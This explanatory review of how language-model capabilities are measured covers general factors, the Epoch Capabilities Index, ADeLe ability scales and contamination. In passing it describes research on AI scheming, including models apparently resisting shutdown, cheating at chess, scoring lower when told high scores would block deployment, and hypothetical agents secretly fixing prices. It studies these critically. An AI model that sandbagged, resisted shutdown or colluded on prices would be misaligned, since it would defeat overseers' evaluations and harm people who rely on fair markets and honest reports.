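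In a much larger sample, most of the abilities did not appear as separate factors. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and narrowed them to 591, mainly by removing near-duplicates. It grouped 12 tests under four abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory: on-the-spot reasoning, mathematical knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular subjects. A statistical model with these four abilities gave impossible results, including negative variances. A model with one general factor and one smaller factor, which combined reading with subject knowledge, fitted acceptably.

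In models, the general factor explained 65.6% of the variation and the average correlation between tests was 0.73, compared with 40% to 50% and about 0.45 to 0.50 in people. This is the strongest evidence against giving models separate scores under human names, because researchers tried to fit the human divisions and failed.

The tests were narrow, though. Nine of the 12 came from the same collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and two history exams counted as tests of reading. None of the 12 required a model to carry out a plan, recover from a mistake or spend a budget. The result is good evidence that exam-style tests each add little separate information, but it doesn't show whether tests of planning, adaptation and resource management would each add more.

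### Does size explain the general factor?

A general factor can also appear without a general ability. If a psychologist gave the same tests to children aged 5 to 15, the older children would do better at nearly everything, and age would produce a large general factor. Kearns argues that size has a similar effect among language models, and proposes a statistical model in which size affects abilities and abilities affect test scores, with some error. On a large set of leaderboard results, this statistical model balanced fit and simplicity better than ordinary factor analysis did, and the dominant factor disappeared.

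Kearns's model also predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than an earlier method by Ruan and colleagues. In that earlier method, one component explained about 80% of the variation among 77 models. Size probably doesn't fully explain the general factor, because the two correlated at only 0.54 in Ilić and Gignac's data, which measured size by number of parameters. But parameter counts are a rough measure of scale, since they leave out how long a model was trained and on what data.

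Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* notes that including old models raises the correlations between benchmarks, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Someone choosing a model today is mostly comparing recent ones, which may differ in less uniform ways.

Newer data still contains one dominant dimension. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. If the categories measured clearly separate abilities, the correlation between different categories should be much lower.

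Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) applied principal component analysis, a technique similar to factor analysis, to models' benchmark scores. The first component captured about half the variation. The second was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at agent tasks, such as operating a computer, and relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude.

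The post offers two explanations for the dominant component. In a "deep" world, one ability determines performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are independent, but customers want models that can do everything, so developers work on each ability separately. Both worlds would produce similar correlations. The Claude pattern is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models of that period didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

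Profiles matter more to an evaluator if each ability depends on developers continuing to work on it. A developer that stopped working on planning could then release a model with a serious new weakness, and a score averaged over dozens of benchmarks might barely change.

The number of factors also varies from study to study. The ADeLe Team, the group behind *General Scales*, attributes this to changes in the models and a lack of variety in the tests. Factor analysis detects an ability only if the tested models differ in it, so new factors can appear when some models gain or lose an ability. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) also criticizes earlier studies for using limited collections of tasks, and reports that a small set of factors remained stable in a larger collection.

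### Can correlated abilities still be uneven?

A defender of profiles can reply that these correlations compare models with each other and don't show that any one model is equally good at everything. Three invented models illustrate this:

| | Knowledge | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 10 |
| Model B | 80 | 20 |
| Model C | 90 | 30 |

If models' scores for planning and knowledge were perfectly correlated, one factor would explain all the variation between models. Every model could still rank at a much lower human percentile for planning than for knowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a zero for long-term memory storage. Those zeros don't distinguish the two models, but they are among the most important facts about both.

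The reply is correct, but it supports only some uses of a profile. From the profile in the table, users can learn not to rely on any of the models for planning, and developers can learn what to work on. The profile doesn't help anyone choose a model, because Model C is best at both knowledge and planning. Evaluators who know about the 60-point gap could also predict each model's planning score from its knowledge score without running another test.

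Real correlations are weaker than this, so profiles can help with some choices. If scores on two tests are normally distributed with a correlation of *r*, the chance that the better of two random models on one test is also better on the other is

½ + arcsin(r) / π

At Ilić and Gignac's average correlation of 0.73, the model that wins on one test also wins on another in 76% of pairs, and the order reverses in about one pair out of four. Reversals should be more common between models with similar scores, which are the ones a buyer is most likely to compare. Noise probably explains few of the reversals in that study, because most of its tests were very reliable.

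### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The strongest alternative to a profile is probably the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines dozens of benchmarks into one number. An ordinary average would penalize a model for taking harder tests. The method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) instead estimates the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, on the same scale. The basic formula has the same shape as the one for a single test question:

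expected score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. ECI makes it possible to compare two models that have no benchmark in common, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks, and it still works after models have reached the top of the older tests. Epoch AI publishes curves that convert an ECI value into an expected score on each benchmark.

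The index has its own weaknesses. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares it to IQ because the size of a point on either scale depends on assumptions in the statistical model. A rise from 160 to 165 therefore isn't necessarily the same improvement as one from 165 to 170. The ADeLe Team adds that the scale can shift as new models and benchmarks enter the calculation.

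A comparison from November 2026 suggests how much one number can leave out. Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11, *The Epoch Brief*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 an ECI of 174 and GPT-6 Astra 169. But Fable did almost twice as well on the Remote Labor Index, which gives agents real freelance projects and counts how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. These are some of the results in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*:

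| Test | Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance projects (Remote Labor Index) | 41.3% | 21.3% | 20.8% |
| Simulated robotics | 64.9% | 39.4% | 29.8% |
| Difficult academic questions, with tools | 74.2% | 67.7% | 57.2% |
| Operating a computer | 89.3% | 87.2% | 79.5% |
| Scientific research | 74.6% | 58.7% | 68.1% |
| Software engineering (FrontierSWE) | 69.9% | 62.3% | 65.5% |
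| Reading charts | 73.4% | 64.4% | 71.0% |

The gap in freelance work could reflect a small difference in general capability rather than a separate ability of Fable's that the ECI missed, because a small difference in capability produces a large difference in scores on a steep enough curve. With an α of 0.2, five extra ECI points would raise a score of 20.8% to about 42%, almost exactly the observed gap. Fable also beat Astra on all ten tests for which Anthropic lists scores for both, as one would expect if a single factor explained most of the difference.

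The comparison shows that an index value alone isn't enough to estimate an agent's success at a particular job. A buyer also needs to know how scores on that job rise with the index, or has to test the agent on the job directly. The comparison doesn't show that scores for planning or adaptation would have predicted the gap, because freelance work isn't a cognitive dimension.

The other two columns give a better reason to look beyond one number. Opus 5.5 and Astra are almost level on freelance projects, but Opus is ahead by 10.5 points on academic questions and Astra by 9.4 on scientific research, so which is better depends on the work. But each score is for a kind of work, and we can't tell from it which abilities produced the result. Anthropic also chose the tests, and another company might choose ones that favor its own models.

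### Predicting success on new tasks

A profile of abilities is most useful if it predicts how a model will perform on new tasks. Zhou and colleagues tested such predictions with a method called ADeLe, released in March 2025 and published in *Nature* in 2026.

GPT-4o first rated what each of 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks requires, using 18 scales. Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning and attention, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. Each scale runs from 0, meaning the question doesn't require the ability at all, to 5 or more. Every level has a written description and three examples.

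For example, suppose Sally leaves a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. The question of where Sally will look might be rated level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with a consensus of five people, so the scales seem clear enough for people and a model to use similarly.

Zhou and colleagues then measure a model's ability on each scale. They use only the questions on which no other demand is higher, so that a failure is less likely to come from something else. They fit a falling curve to the model's success rate at each level of demand, and the model's ability is the level at which the curve predicts 50% success. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of natural science.

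Unlike an average score, this ability score doesn't depend on how many of the test's questions are hard. Llama answered 62% of the selected science questions correctly. Adding hundreds of copies of the level 5 questions would lower that average to below 40%, but Llama's ability score would still be 4.3. Most published profiles consist of averages, so their shape depends partly on which dimensions had the harder tasks.

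The profiles of 15 models showed that knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while training in step-by-step reasoning improved logic, mathematics and, more surprisingly, the understanding of other minds. A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek got 69.8% of all the questions right, and Llama 3.1 405B got 68.3%. Those averages are close, but the general pattern suggests that the smaller model is the better choice for a logic problem and the larger one for an obscure fact.

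For each model, the researchers trained a simple program to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly. The program used the question's 18 ratings and an estimate of how hard the answer was to guess, and it gave a probability of success. They measured the program's accuracy with the AUROC, which is the chance that a question the model got right received a higher probability than one it got wrong. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

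| Questions to predict | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 |

On familiar tasks, a Llama model fine-tuned to predict success from the text of the questions did as well as the predictor based on ratings, but training it took 300 hours on a graphics processor, compared with four seconds on a laptop chip. Its score fell to 0.79 on new tasks and much further on new benchmarks. The ratings therefore seem to capture something that carries over between kinds of question. The predictions for reasoning models worsened most on new benchmarks, by 0.05 to 0.11, which is a concern because most leading models now reason.

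These results are the best evidence in favor of profiles, but they don't quite settle the comparison with a single score. Zhou and colleagues point out that a model's average accuracy has an AUROC of 0.5, since it gives every question the same chance of success. That is easy to beat. A fairer baseline would combine one ability score for the model with one difficulty rating for each question, and would do much better than 0.5. The ADeLe Team reports that the time a person needs is a very predictive rating by itself, and that adding the other dimensions improves predictions substantially.

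ADeLe also covers text questions rather than long tasks, and none of its 18 scales is called planning, adaptation or resource management. The researchers acknowledge that few of their benchmarks involve interaction or adaptive decisions. The claim that a profile can predict where an agent will fail therefore remains untested.

### Turning a profile back into one number

Even people who prefer profiles often want a total for ranking systems. The weights matter, as they did in DSGBench, but so does the formula. Suppose an agent scores 90 for planning, 80 for adaptation and 10 for resource management. Its developer can improve either planning or resource management by ten points:

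| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original profile (90, 80, 10) | 60 | 42 | 10 |
| Planning rises to 100 | 63 | 43 | 10 |
| Resource management rises to 20 | 63 | 52 | 20 |

The arithmetic mean adds the scores and divides by three, so both improvements raise it equally. This makes sense if the agent does separate jobs that each need one ability. The geometric mean is the cube root of the product of the three scores, so it rises much more when the weakest ability improves. It suits work in which every stage has to succeed, because the chances of success then multiply. The minimum suits tasks like the one at the start of this section, where one missing ability was enough to cause failure.

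The minimum is also the most sensitive to noise. If an agent's true score is 60 on each of ten dimensions and each measurement has a standard error of 5, its lowest measured score will average about 52. Adding more dimensions would lower that average further, even if the agent stayed the same.

A geometric mean is zero if any one score is zero. The AGI scores of Hendrycks and colleagues, 27% for GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5, are arithmetic means. Both models scored zero on memory storage, so both would have a geometric mean of zero, which hides the progress between them. Replacing each zero with 1% gives geometric means of about 9% for GPT-4 and 39% for GPT-5. Replacing each with 0.1% gives about 4% and 31%, though this change would hardly affect the arithmetic means.

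## What can a human label wrongly suggest about a language model?

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized AI researchers for naming parts of their programs after abilities they hoped the programs would have. He called such names "wishful mnemonics". For example, a researcher might name a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" and then talk as if the program understood something. The blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023), which excerpts an essay by the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell, repeats his advice to rename the loop "G0034" and see whether you can still convince anyone that it understands.

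McDermott's advice also applies to a cognitive profile. "G0034: 85th percentile" would mean only that a system did better than 85% of some group of people on some set of tasks. "Planning: 85th percentile" is easier to read, but readers may assume that the system plans the way people do, that it would plan equally well elsewhere, that it has the other skills of a good planner, and that a system with a low score can't plan. Such assumptions are fairly safe for a person but may be false for a language model.

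Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, analyzed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that human terms for language models were common and becoming more so. They accept that the terms are often useful, but are concerned that the terms carry hidden assumptions, such as the idea that models should take tests designed for people.

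### What the word "planning" adds

People who solve a Tower of London problem usually picture a few moves ahead. A language model might do something similar, recall a solution from its training data, or use a method that no person would. Neel Nanda and colleagues found such a method in a small network trained on clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2. The network added numbers correctly by converting them into rotations, rather than by counting around the clock as a person might.

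Good performance on one task also doesn't guarantee good performance on a similar one. For example, GPT-4 failed almost every Blocksworld problem once the actions had new names. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) mentions machines that solved college-level mathematics problems but could fail at 1+1+1+1+1+1+1. Current models are much more consistent than these, but each new model still needs testing.

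A language model may also lack the skills that usually accompany an ability in people. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) uses the bar exam as an example. Reports that a language model had passed it encouraged people to trust such models with legal work, and a US judge in Wyoming later sanctioned three lawyers for citing cases that an AI system had invented. Most people who know enough law to pass the exam also know that they can't make up a case. The example is only an anecdote, the exam doesn't test legal research, and the lawyers should have checked the cases. But a similar gap appears in Hendrycks and colleagues' scores, where GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new memories, a combination that hardly any healthy adult has.

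### When the same test measures something else

Psychologists have a formal way to ask whether a test works equally well in two groups. A test has measurement invariance if people with the same level of the underlying trait have the same chances of getting each score, whichever group they belong to. In symbols,

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

where X is the score, ξ the trait, g the group, and F the distribution of scores. Once we know someone's trait level, knowing their group shouldn't help us predict their score. An arithmetic test with long word problems would violate this if some of the test-takers were still learning English. Two people who were equally good at arithmetic would then tend to get different scores.

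Adding a constant to the factor model behind Miyake's study shows what can go wrong:

X = α + λξ + ε

As before, λ is how strongly the score depends on the trait and ε is everything else. The added α is the average score of someone with a trait level of zero. Suppose that for people α is 20 and λ is 10 on a planning test, and that a language model scores 70. What the score means depends on the values of α and λ for language models:

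| Values for language models | Planning ability behind a score of 70 |
|---|---|
| α = 20, λ = 10 (same as people) | 5 |
| α = 50, λ = 10 (extra points from familiar puzzles) | 2 |
| α = 20, λ = 5 (score depends less on planning) | 10 |

If only α differs between people and language models, an evaluator can still compare models with each other, because ten extra points correspond to one extra unit of ability in both groups. Comparing a model with people requires both α and λ to be the same. DeepMind's proposed profiles express every score as a human percentile, so reading a percentile as a level of the underlying ability requires this stronger invariance.

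Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers skip this check. They compare the practice to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but the robot has no pulse to measure. In their view, designers calibrate a psychological test for a particular population, and scores from outside that population don't have the same meaning until someone repeats the calibration.

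They illustrate this with a personality questionnaire that measures five traits. One item asks whether a person "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", and should reflect open-mindedness. In a sample of 470 people, the item's loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, so the trait explained 0.60², or 36%, of the variation in answers. When the researchers gave the questionnaire to a 2023 version of GPT-4 a hundred times, the loading was 0.25 and the trait explained about 6%.

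That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the human sample contained 470 different people, while the other sample was one model answering a hundred times. The differences between the model's runs come mostly from random sampling, so they wouldn't reflect a stable trait even if the model had one. If one person filled in the questionnaire a hundred times, the small variations between attempts probably wouldn't follow the five traits either. GPT-4 also gave the same answer every time to 18 of the 60 items, as a model with a very stable personality would, and the researchers had to drop those items. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating a model as a population is open to dispute, but they add that measurement invariance also failed in earlier tests that created more variation, for example by assigning the model different personas.

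Their point about average scores is more convincing. Many questionnaires pair an item such as "is talkative" with an opposite such as "tends to be quiet" and reverse the scoring of the second. A model that answers "agree a little" to everything gets 4 out of 5 on the first and 2 on the second, for an average of 3. Human averages on the five traits range from 2.89 to 3.66, so this model would appear to have a normal human personality even though its answers contradict each other. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023), an earlier paper from the same research, found this pattern in models trained to follow instructions. Ability tests can have the same problem. On card sorting, a program that always sorts by shape scores about as well as the average model.

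*The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports that models' questionnaire answers about themselves don't match how they behave. It also cites Löhn and colleagues (2024), among others, for the warning that psychological tasks contain implicit assumptions that don't fully hold for machines.

All of this evidence concerns personality, and planning may be different because a plan either works or doesn't. The closest evidence on abilities is Ilić and Gignac's study, which avoided the problem with the GPT-4 sample by treating 591 models as the individuals. The four human abilities still did not separate. Invariance may not hold even between language models. Sühr and colleagues point out that MMLU, a popular exam-style benchmark, has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions, so extra training in law can raise a model's average more than extra training in chemistry, though it would be odd to say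 that the law training had made the model more generally intelligent.

### Tests that models have already seen

Psychologists try to keep intelligence tests secret, because a test is ruined if people practice on its actual questions. Language models learn from much of the public internet, which includes many published tests, explanations of how to score them and papers about typical results. These materials contaminate a test when they are in the training data.

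The problem is older than language models. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet describes how developers could look at the tasks in a human intelligence test, work out a general solution themselves, and write it into a program. The program would then score well because of the developers' intelligence.

Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, checked 21 models for knowledge of four published questionnaires on personality and values:

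| Test of the model's knowledge | Average model | GPT-5 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce an item from its number (similarity to the original) | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.32 for a plain description of the trait |
| Fill in an item's missing keyword | 39% | 79% | No clean baseline |
| Name the trait an item measures (F1 score) | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.20 for guessing among five traits |
| Answer so as to get a target score (average error) | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.73 for random answers on a five-point scale |

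Han and colleagues conclude that contamination is strong, but only part of this table supports that conclusion. The average model reproduced items no better than a general description of the trait would. Someone who had never seen the questionnaire could also guess that "is talkative" measures extraversion, and job applicants can often tell which answers an employer wants. GPT-5's results in the first two rows are much better evidence of exposure. The last row matters because a model that can produce whatever score it aims for could also do so during a real test, although Han and colleagues don't show that any model does.

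Contamination also affects some comparisons more than others. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) reanalyzes published answers to individual benchmark questions and reaches the conclusion in its title. This would be expected if contamination mainly raised α by a similar amount for every model. A buyer choosing between two models could then still trust their ranking, but a claim that a model plans better than 85% of people could be badly wrong, because the people hadn't seen the answers.

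### Small changes to a familiar test

One way to check for memorized answers is to change a test slightly so that the right answer changes too. A classic test of theory of mind uses a container with a misleading label, such as a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". Suppose Sam, who has never seen the bag before, reads the label. To answer correctly, a child has to say that Sam thinks the bag contains chocolate, even though the child knows it contains popcorn. In early 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that language models could pass tests like this at about the level of nine-year-olds.

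In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), Tomer Ullman made small changes to the stories. In one version the bag was transparent, so Sam could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still answered that Sam would think the bag held chocolate. A person who understood the original story would rarely make this mistake, so the model's success on the original was poor evidence that it understood what other people believe.

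It's less obvious what the failure revealed. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the transparent-container story a little at a time to find out which step made models fail. Models often seemed to miss that someone who sees a transparent container will recognize what is inside. If so, they may have lacked common sense about containers rather than the ability to reason about beliefs. But working out what a person knows from what they can see is arguably part of theory of mind, so the study doesn't fully rule out a failure of theory of mind.

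Newer reasoning models cope better with changes to the wording and the task, according to *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026). De Haan and colleagues tested reasoning models such as GPT-5 and ran Claude both with and without its reasoning. They wrote new stories based on each of Ullman's principles, because models might have seen the originals by then. They think the reasoning models have become more reliable at finding the right answer, rather than acquiring a new kind of social reasoning. That distinction should matter to a researcher who wants to know what the label "theory of mind" refers to, even if it may not matter to someone who uses the model.

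### When a low score hides an ability

Besides making models look better than they are, a human label can make them look worse if evaluators take the human way of showing an ability as the only way. Firestone borrows the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what a system knows or can do in principle, and performance, which is what it does on a particular occasion. For example, people who say "I swimmed yesterday" usually know the correct form.

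Psychologists who study babies rely on this distinction. Babies drop their toys without seeming to expect them to fall, which could mean that they don't understand gravity, or just that they have poor control of their hands. To find out, researchers showed babies objects that appeared to float. The babies stared at these longer than at objects resting on a surface, as if surprised, so their clumsiness had hidden what they knew about gravity.

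Firestone recommends "species-fair" comparisons, in which evaluators give the machine human limits, give people the machine's limits, or design a different task for each that tests the same ability. The second approach would suit the Tower of Hanoi. If people had to write out hundreds of moves without seeing the pegs, as the models Shojaee and colleagues tested did, many would probably lose track, but we wouldn't conclude that they couldn't plan.

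In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue that researchers usually question whether a model's success shows a real ability, but accept its failure as evidence that the ability is missing. They call this mistake auxiliary oversight because it overlooks auxiliary factors, which affect the score without being part of the ability.

In one comparison, people seemed better than language models at matching verbs to subjects in complicated nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen added a few worked examples to the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. Researchers have also disagreed about letter puzzles. For example, if ABC becomes ABE, then MNO should become MNQ. Early GPT models solved many such puzzles but did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet, so Martha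 Lewis and Melanie Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet requires counting positions, which the models did badly without software tools.

Limits on computation can also hide an ability. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that had to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars but needed larger jars because something was too big. The model preferred the wrong answer, "jars", when it had only a few internal processing steps. Given more steps on the same question, it switched to "glow sticks". GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 similarly depended on its harness.

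The second bias they describe is mechanistic chauvinism, refusing to credit a model with an ability because its method differs from the human one. The network that adds by rotation has a general method for its kind of addition, so it would be strange to say that it can't add. A table of memorized sums, by contrast, fails on any sum it doesn't contain. Millière and Rathkopf judge a method by how general and flexible it is, even when it is unlike a human one.

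Evaluators can also set the human standard too high. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the philosopher Cameron Buckner's term "anthropofabulation" for scoring machines or animals against an inflated picture of human ability. One mistake in Blocksworld, for example, doesn't prove that a model can't plan, since 22% of people in the small human baseline didn't find a valid plan either. Giorgio Gilestro, a neurobiologist at Imperial College London, describes a related "mimicry trap", in which people admit that a performance was good but dismiss it as imitation. One of his examples is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved eighteenth-century poet whose critics discounted her work.

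These warnings are fair, but someone could use auxiliary factors to excuse any failure and imitation to dismiss any success. Both explanations are useful when they make predictions that can be tested. If a model fails at letter puzzles because of counting, a counting tool should fix most of the failures. If a model is only imitating familiar plans, it should do much worse on disguised problems, as GPT-4 did and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly did not. An owner who needs a working agent may care less about competence, because an agent that can plan in principle but loses track of its stock will still run out of drinks.

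### Lessons from talking apes

Psychologists have argued at length about applying human labels to another species' behavior. In the 1960s, Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching American Sign Language to a young chimpanzee, Washoe, who learned 132 signs over the first few years. Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. By 1978, after similar reports about other apes, the psychologist Francine Patterson claimed that language was no longer exclusively human.

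The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped to confirm that apes could learn language by teaching sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. He recorded the sessions, counted the signs, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realizing it. Nim's longest "sentence" had 16 signs, mostly repeated requests for an orange, and no recognizable grammar. Nim seemed to have learned to keep signing until the food arrived. Firestone regards the project as a species-fair test that confirmed a real difference between apes and humans, because signing didn't depend on an ape's vocal tract and Nim still didn't master the language.

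In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue that research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people didn't intend, was repeating the mistakes of the ape studies. They say the work published by mid-2025 relied on anecdotes, often lacked control conditions, had no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and described results in exaggerated terms. For example, one study of models cheating at chess counted unexpected moves as possible attempts to confuse the opponent, although they could have been bad moves.

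Some studies gave a model two conflicting instructions, such as finishing its task and allowing a shutdown, and treated its wavering as a sign that it was resisting. Summerfield and colleagues suggest running the same test with a harmless conflict as a control, such as which of two desserts to recommend. If the model wavers just as much over dessert, its behavior in the shutdown test is weak evidence of any wish to survive.

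Evaluators who write about planning can make the same mistakes. Tang and colleagues' diagnosis of an inflexible StarCraft agent and the story of the Turn Bench farm are memorable anecdotes, like the one about the swan.

Some of the criticisms have good replies. A single example can be strong evidence that a system has an ability, though not of how often it uses it. If a model solves an unfamiliar puzzle that takes 40 moves, with four options and only one right each time, the chance of doing so at random is 1 in 4⁴⁰, or about 1 in 10²⁴. "Water bird" is far weaker evidence because Washoe might have been naming the water and then the bird. Anecdotes are also enough to disprove a developer's claim that a model never does something. Researchers can rerun a model thousands of times from the same starting point, which nobody could do with Washoe. Summerfield and colleagues themselves praise the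 field for sharing its data and code.

The criticism of mental language is harder to accept in full. Deceiving someone means trying to make them believe something you don't believe yourself, so a researcher can't define deception without mentioning beliefs and aims. Summerfield and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that models play many roles and that an actor who plays a gangster isn't a gangster. But if users nearly always meet the same character, it makes sense to describe that character's goals. Words such as "plans" and "wants" are justified to the extent that they help predict the system's behavior in new situations better than a simpler description would.

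### Are labels safe if they describe only results?

Burnell and colleagues have a defense against many of these objections, because their taxonomy follows Marr in defining abilities by results. Marr separated three questions about any system that processes information: what it computes and why, what procedure it uses, and what physical parts carry out that procedure. If "planning" refers only to what a system computes and why, the label doesn't imply a human-like method.

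This answers part of Sühr and colleagues' argument well. A robot can't have a pulse, because a pulse is by definition produced by a heart, but a stopwatch can time a car as well as a runner. Planning, understood as finding actions that reach a goal, is more like speed, whereas personality is probably more like a pulse. Human psychology can therefore supply useful tasks even if it doesn't explain how a model performs them. *Machine Psychology*, a 2023 paper, proposes studying language models with the methods of psychology experiments because the models' behavior has become so complex.

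A stopwatch can time a runner and a car equally accurately, but what else we can infer from their times depends on how each one moves. A runner who covers 100 meters in 11 seconds is probably fit and could also climb stairs quickly, while a car with the same time can't climb stairs at all.

Two programs can also get the same score on a mental task and differ on inputs outside the test. Suppose one program has a table of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and another carries out ordinary addition. Both get a perfect score on a test of those sums, but only the second can add 250 and 250. Marr's first question is about what a system computes for every possible input, and a test covers only some of them. To find out how a system handles the rest, an evaluator has to test them or know something about the system's procedure.

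| Claim based on a high planning score | Does it follow if "planning" means only the result? |
|---|---|
| The system solves problems like those in the test more often than most of the human sample | Yes, if the problems were new to it and the conditions were comparable |
| It will solve longer or less familiar problems | Only with further tests or knowledge of its procedure |
| It looks ahead the way people do | No |
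| It can also count, remember instructions and notice its mistakes | No, unless the test required these |
| It will make sensible plans when nobody asks it to | No |

Burnell and colleagues mostly keep to the claims in the first row, but they also want profiles to identify weaknesses that will cause trouble in practice, and that claim belongs in the second row. The defense also requires a test that fits its own definition. The label "adaptive learning" is inaccurate even as a description of DSGBench results, because an agent can earn the score without learning anything.

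### Good planners and good plans

A planning test usually provides the goal, asks for a plan and checks whether it would work. An agent at work also has to decide which goals to pursue, whether to plan at all and whether to act on the plan it finds. For any particular kind of plan, the chance that the agent carries it out is

P(carries it out) = P(takes up the goal) × P(finds a plan, given the goal) × P(acts on it, given the plan)

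The test estimates only the middle term. Suppose two agents run competing shops and could earn more by secretly fixing prices:

| | Takes up the goal | Finds a workable plan | Acts on it | Fixes prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1% | 95% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Agent B | 60% | 50% | 90% | 27% |

Agent A plans much better than agent B, but B is over 50 times as likely to fix prices. Swapping their figures for taking up the goal and acting on the plan wouldn't change their planning scores. You therefore can't tell from a high planning score which plans an agent will choose. A very low score is slightly more informative, because an agent that can't find a complicated plan can't carry one out unless someone gives it one.

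Better planning also increases the effect of an existing tendency. If B's chance of finding a workable plan rose from 50% to 95%, its chance of fixing prices would rise from 27% to 51%, even if its inclinations stayed the same. The same improvement would barely affect an agent with A's inclinations. Measuring those inclinations requires tests that leave the choice open, as EconEvals' litmus tests do.

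Burnell and colleagues count a system's typical problem-solving strategies among its propensities, so an agent might be able to plan well but usually not do so. A propensity can also change an ability score. In one study that Summerfield and colleagues describe, researchers told a model that it wouldn't be deployed if it answered more than half of the questions correctly. It then scored lower than it did without that instruction, so the lower score alone would understate its mathematical ability.

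## How can an evaluator check that a test measures the ability it names?

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant that everyone in a group can reach, afford and eat at. In 846 attempts at that task, agents chose the right restaurant 828 times (98%), but only 220 attempts (26%) passed. The request also asked which files had settled the budget and the timing, and 518 attempts failed only because the agent didn't name the right files. This strict scoring is reasonable because ShellBench measures whether the finished work meets every requirement. But an evaluator who reported the pass rate as a "planning" score would conclude that agents are bad at planning a dinner, when most of the failures were in naming files.

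Some checks for this kind of mistake take almost no effort, while others need hundreds of runs or a group of human volunteers, so it makes sense to start with the easiest ones.

### The claim and its rivals

Before running a test, an evaluator can write down what a score is supposed to show and what else could produce it. In the shop example, agent A's earnings fell from 900 to 500 after prices changed, a much larger drop than agent B's. This might show that B adjusts its orders sensibly when prices change without warning and A doesn't. But the prices of B's goods may hardly have changed, A may have been unlucky, or A may no longer have been able to read its suppliers' messages. The evaluator can tell these explanations apart by changing one thing and running the shop again, since each would lead to a different result.

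Bean and colleagues, whose review drew on 29 experts, recommend that evaluators state what their definition of an ability leaves out and measure the parts of a compound ability separately. In about 61% of the benchmarks they reviewed, the target was defined as a compound of several abilities. They also recommend testing unrelated skills separately and letting a model retry when its answer is in the wrong format. For the restaurant task, that would mean scoring the choice of restaurant separately from the list of files.

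The choice of tasks can also undermine a claim. About 12% of the papers took their tasks only from data that was easy to obtain, and another 27% did so in part. Questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators, for example, use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model that struggles with larger numbers could still do well on them. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. These percentages are approximate, because agreement between two reviewers of the same paper averaged only 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

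### New prices or a new message format?

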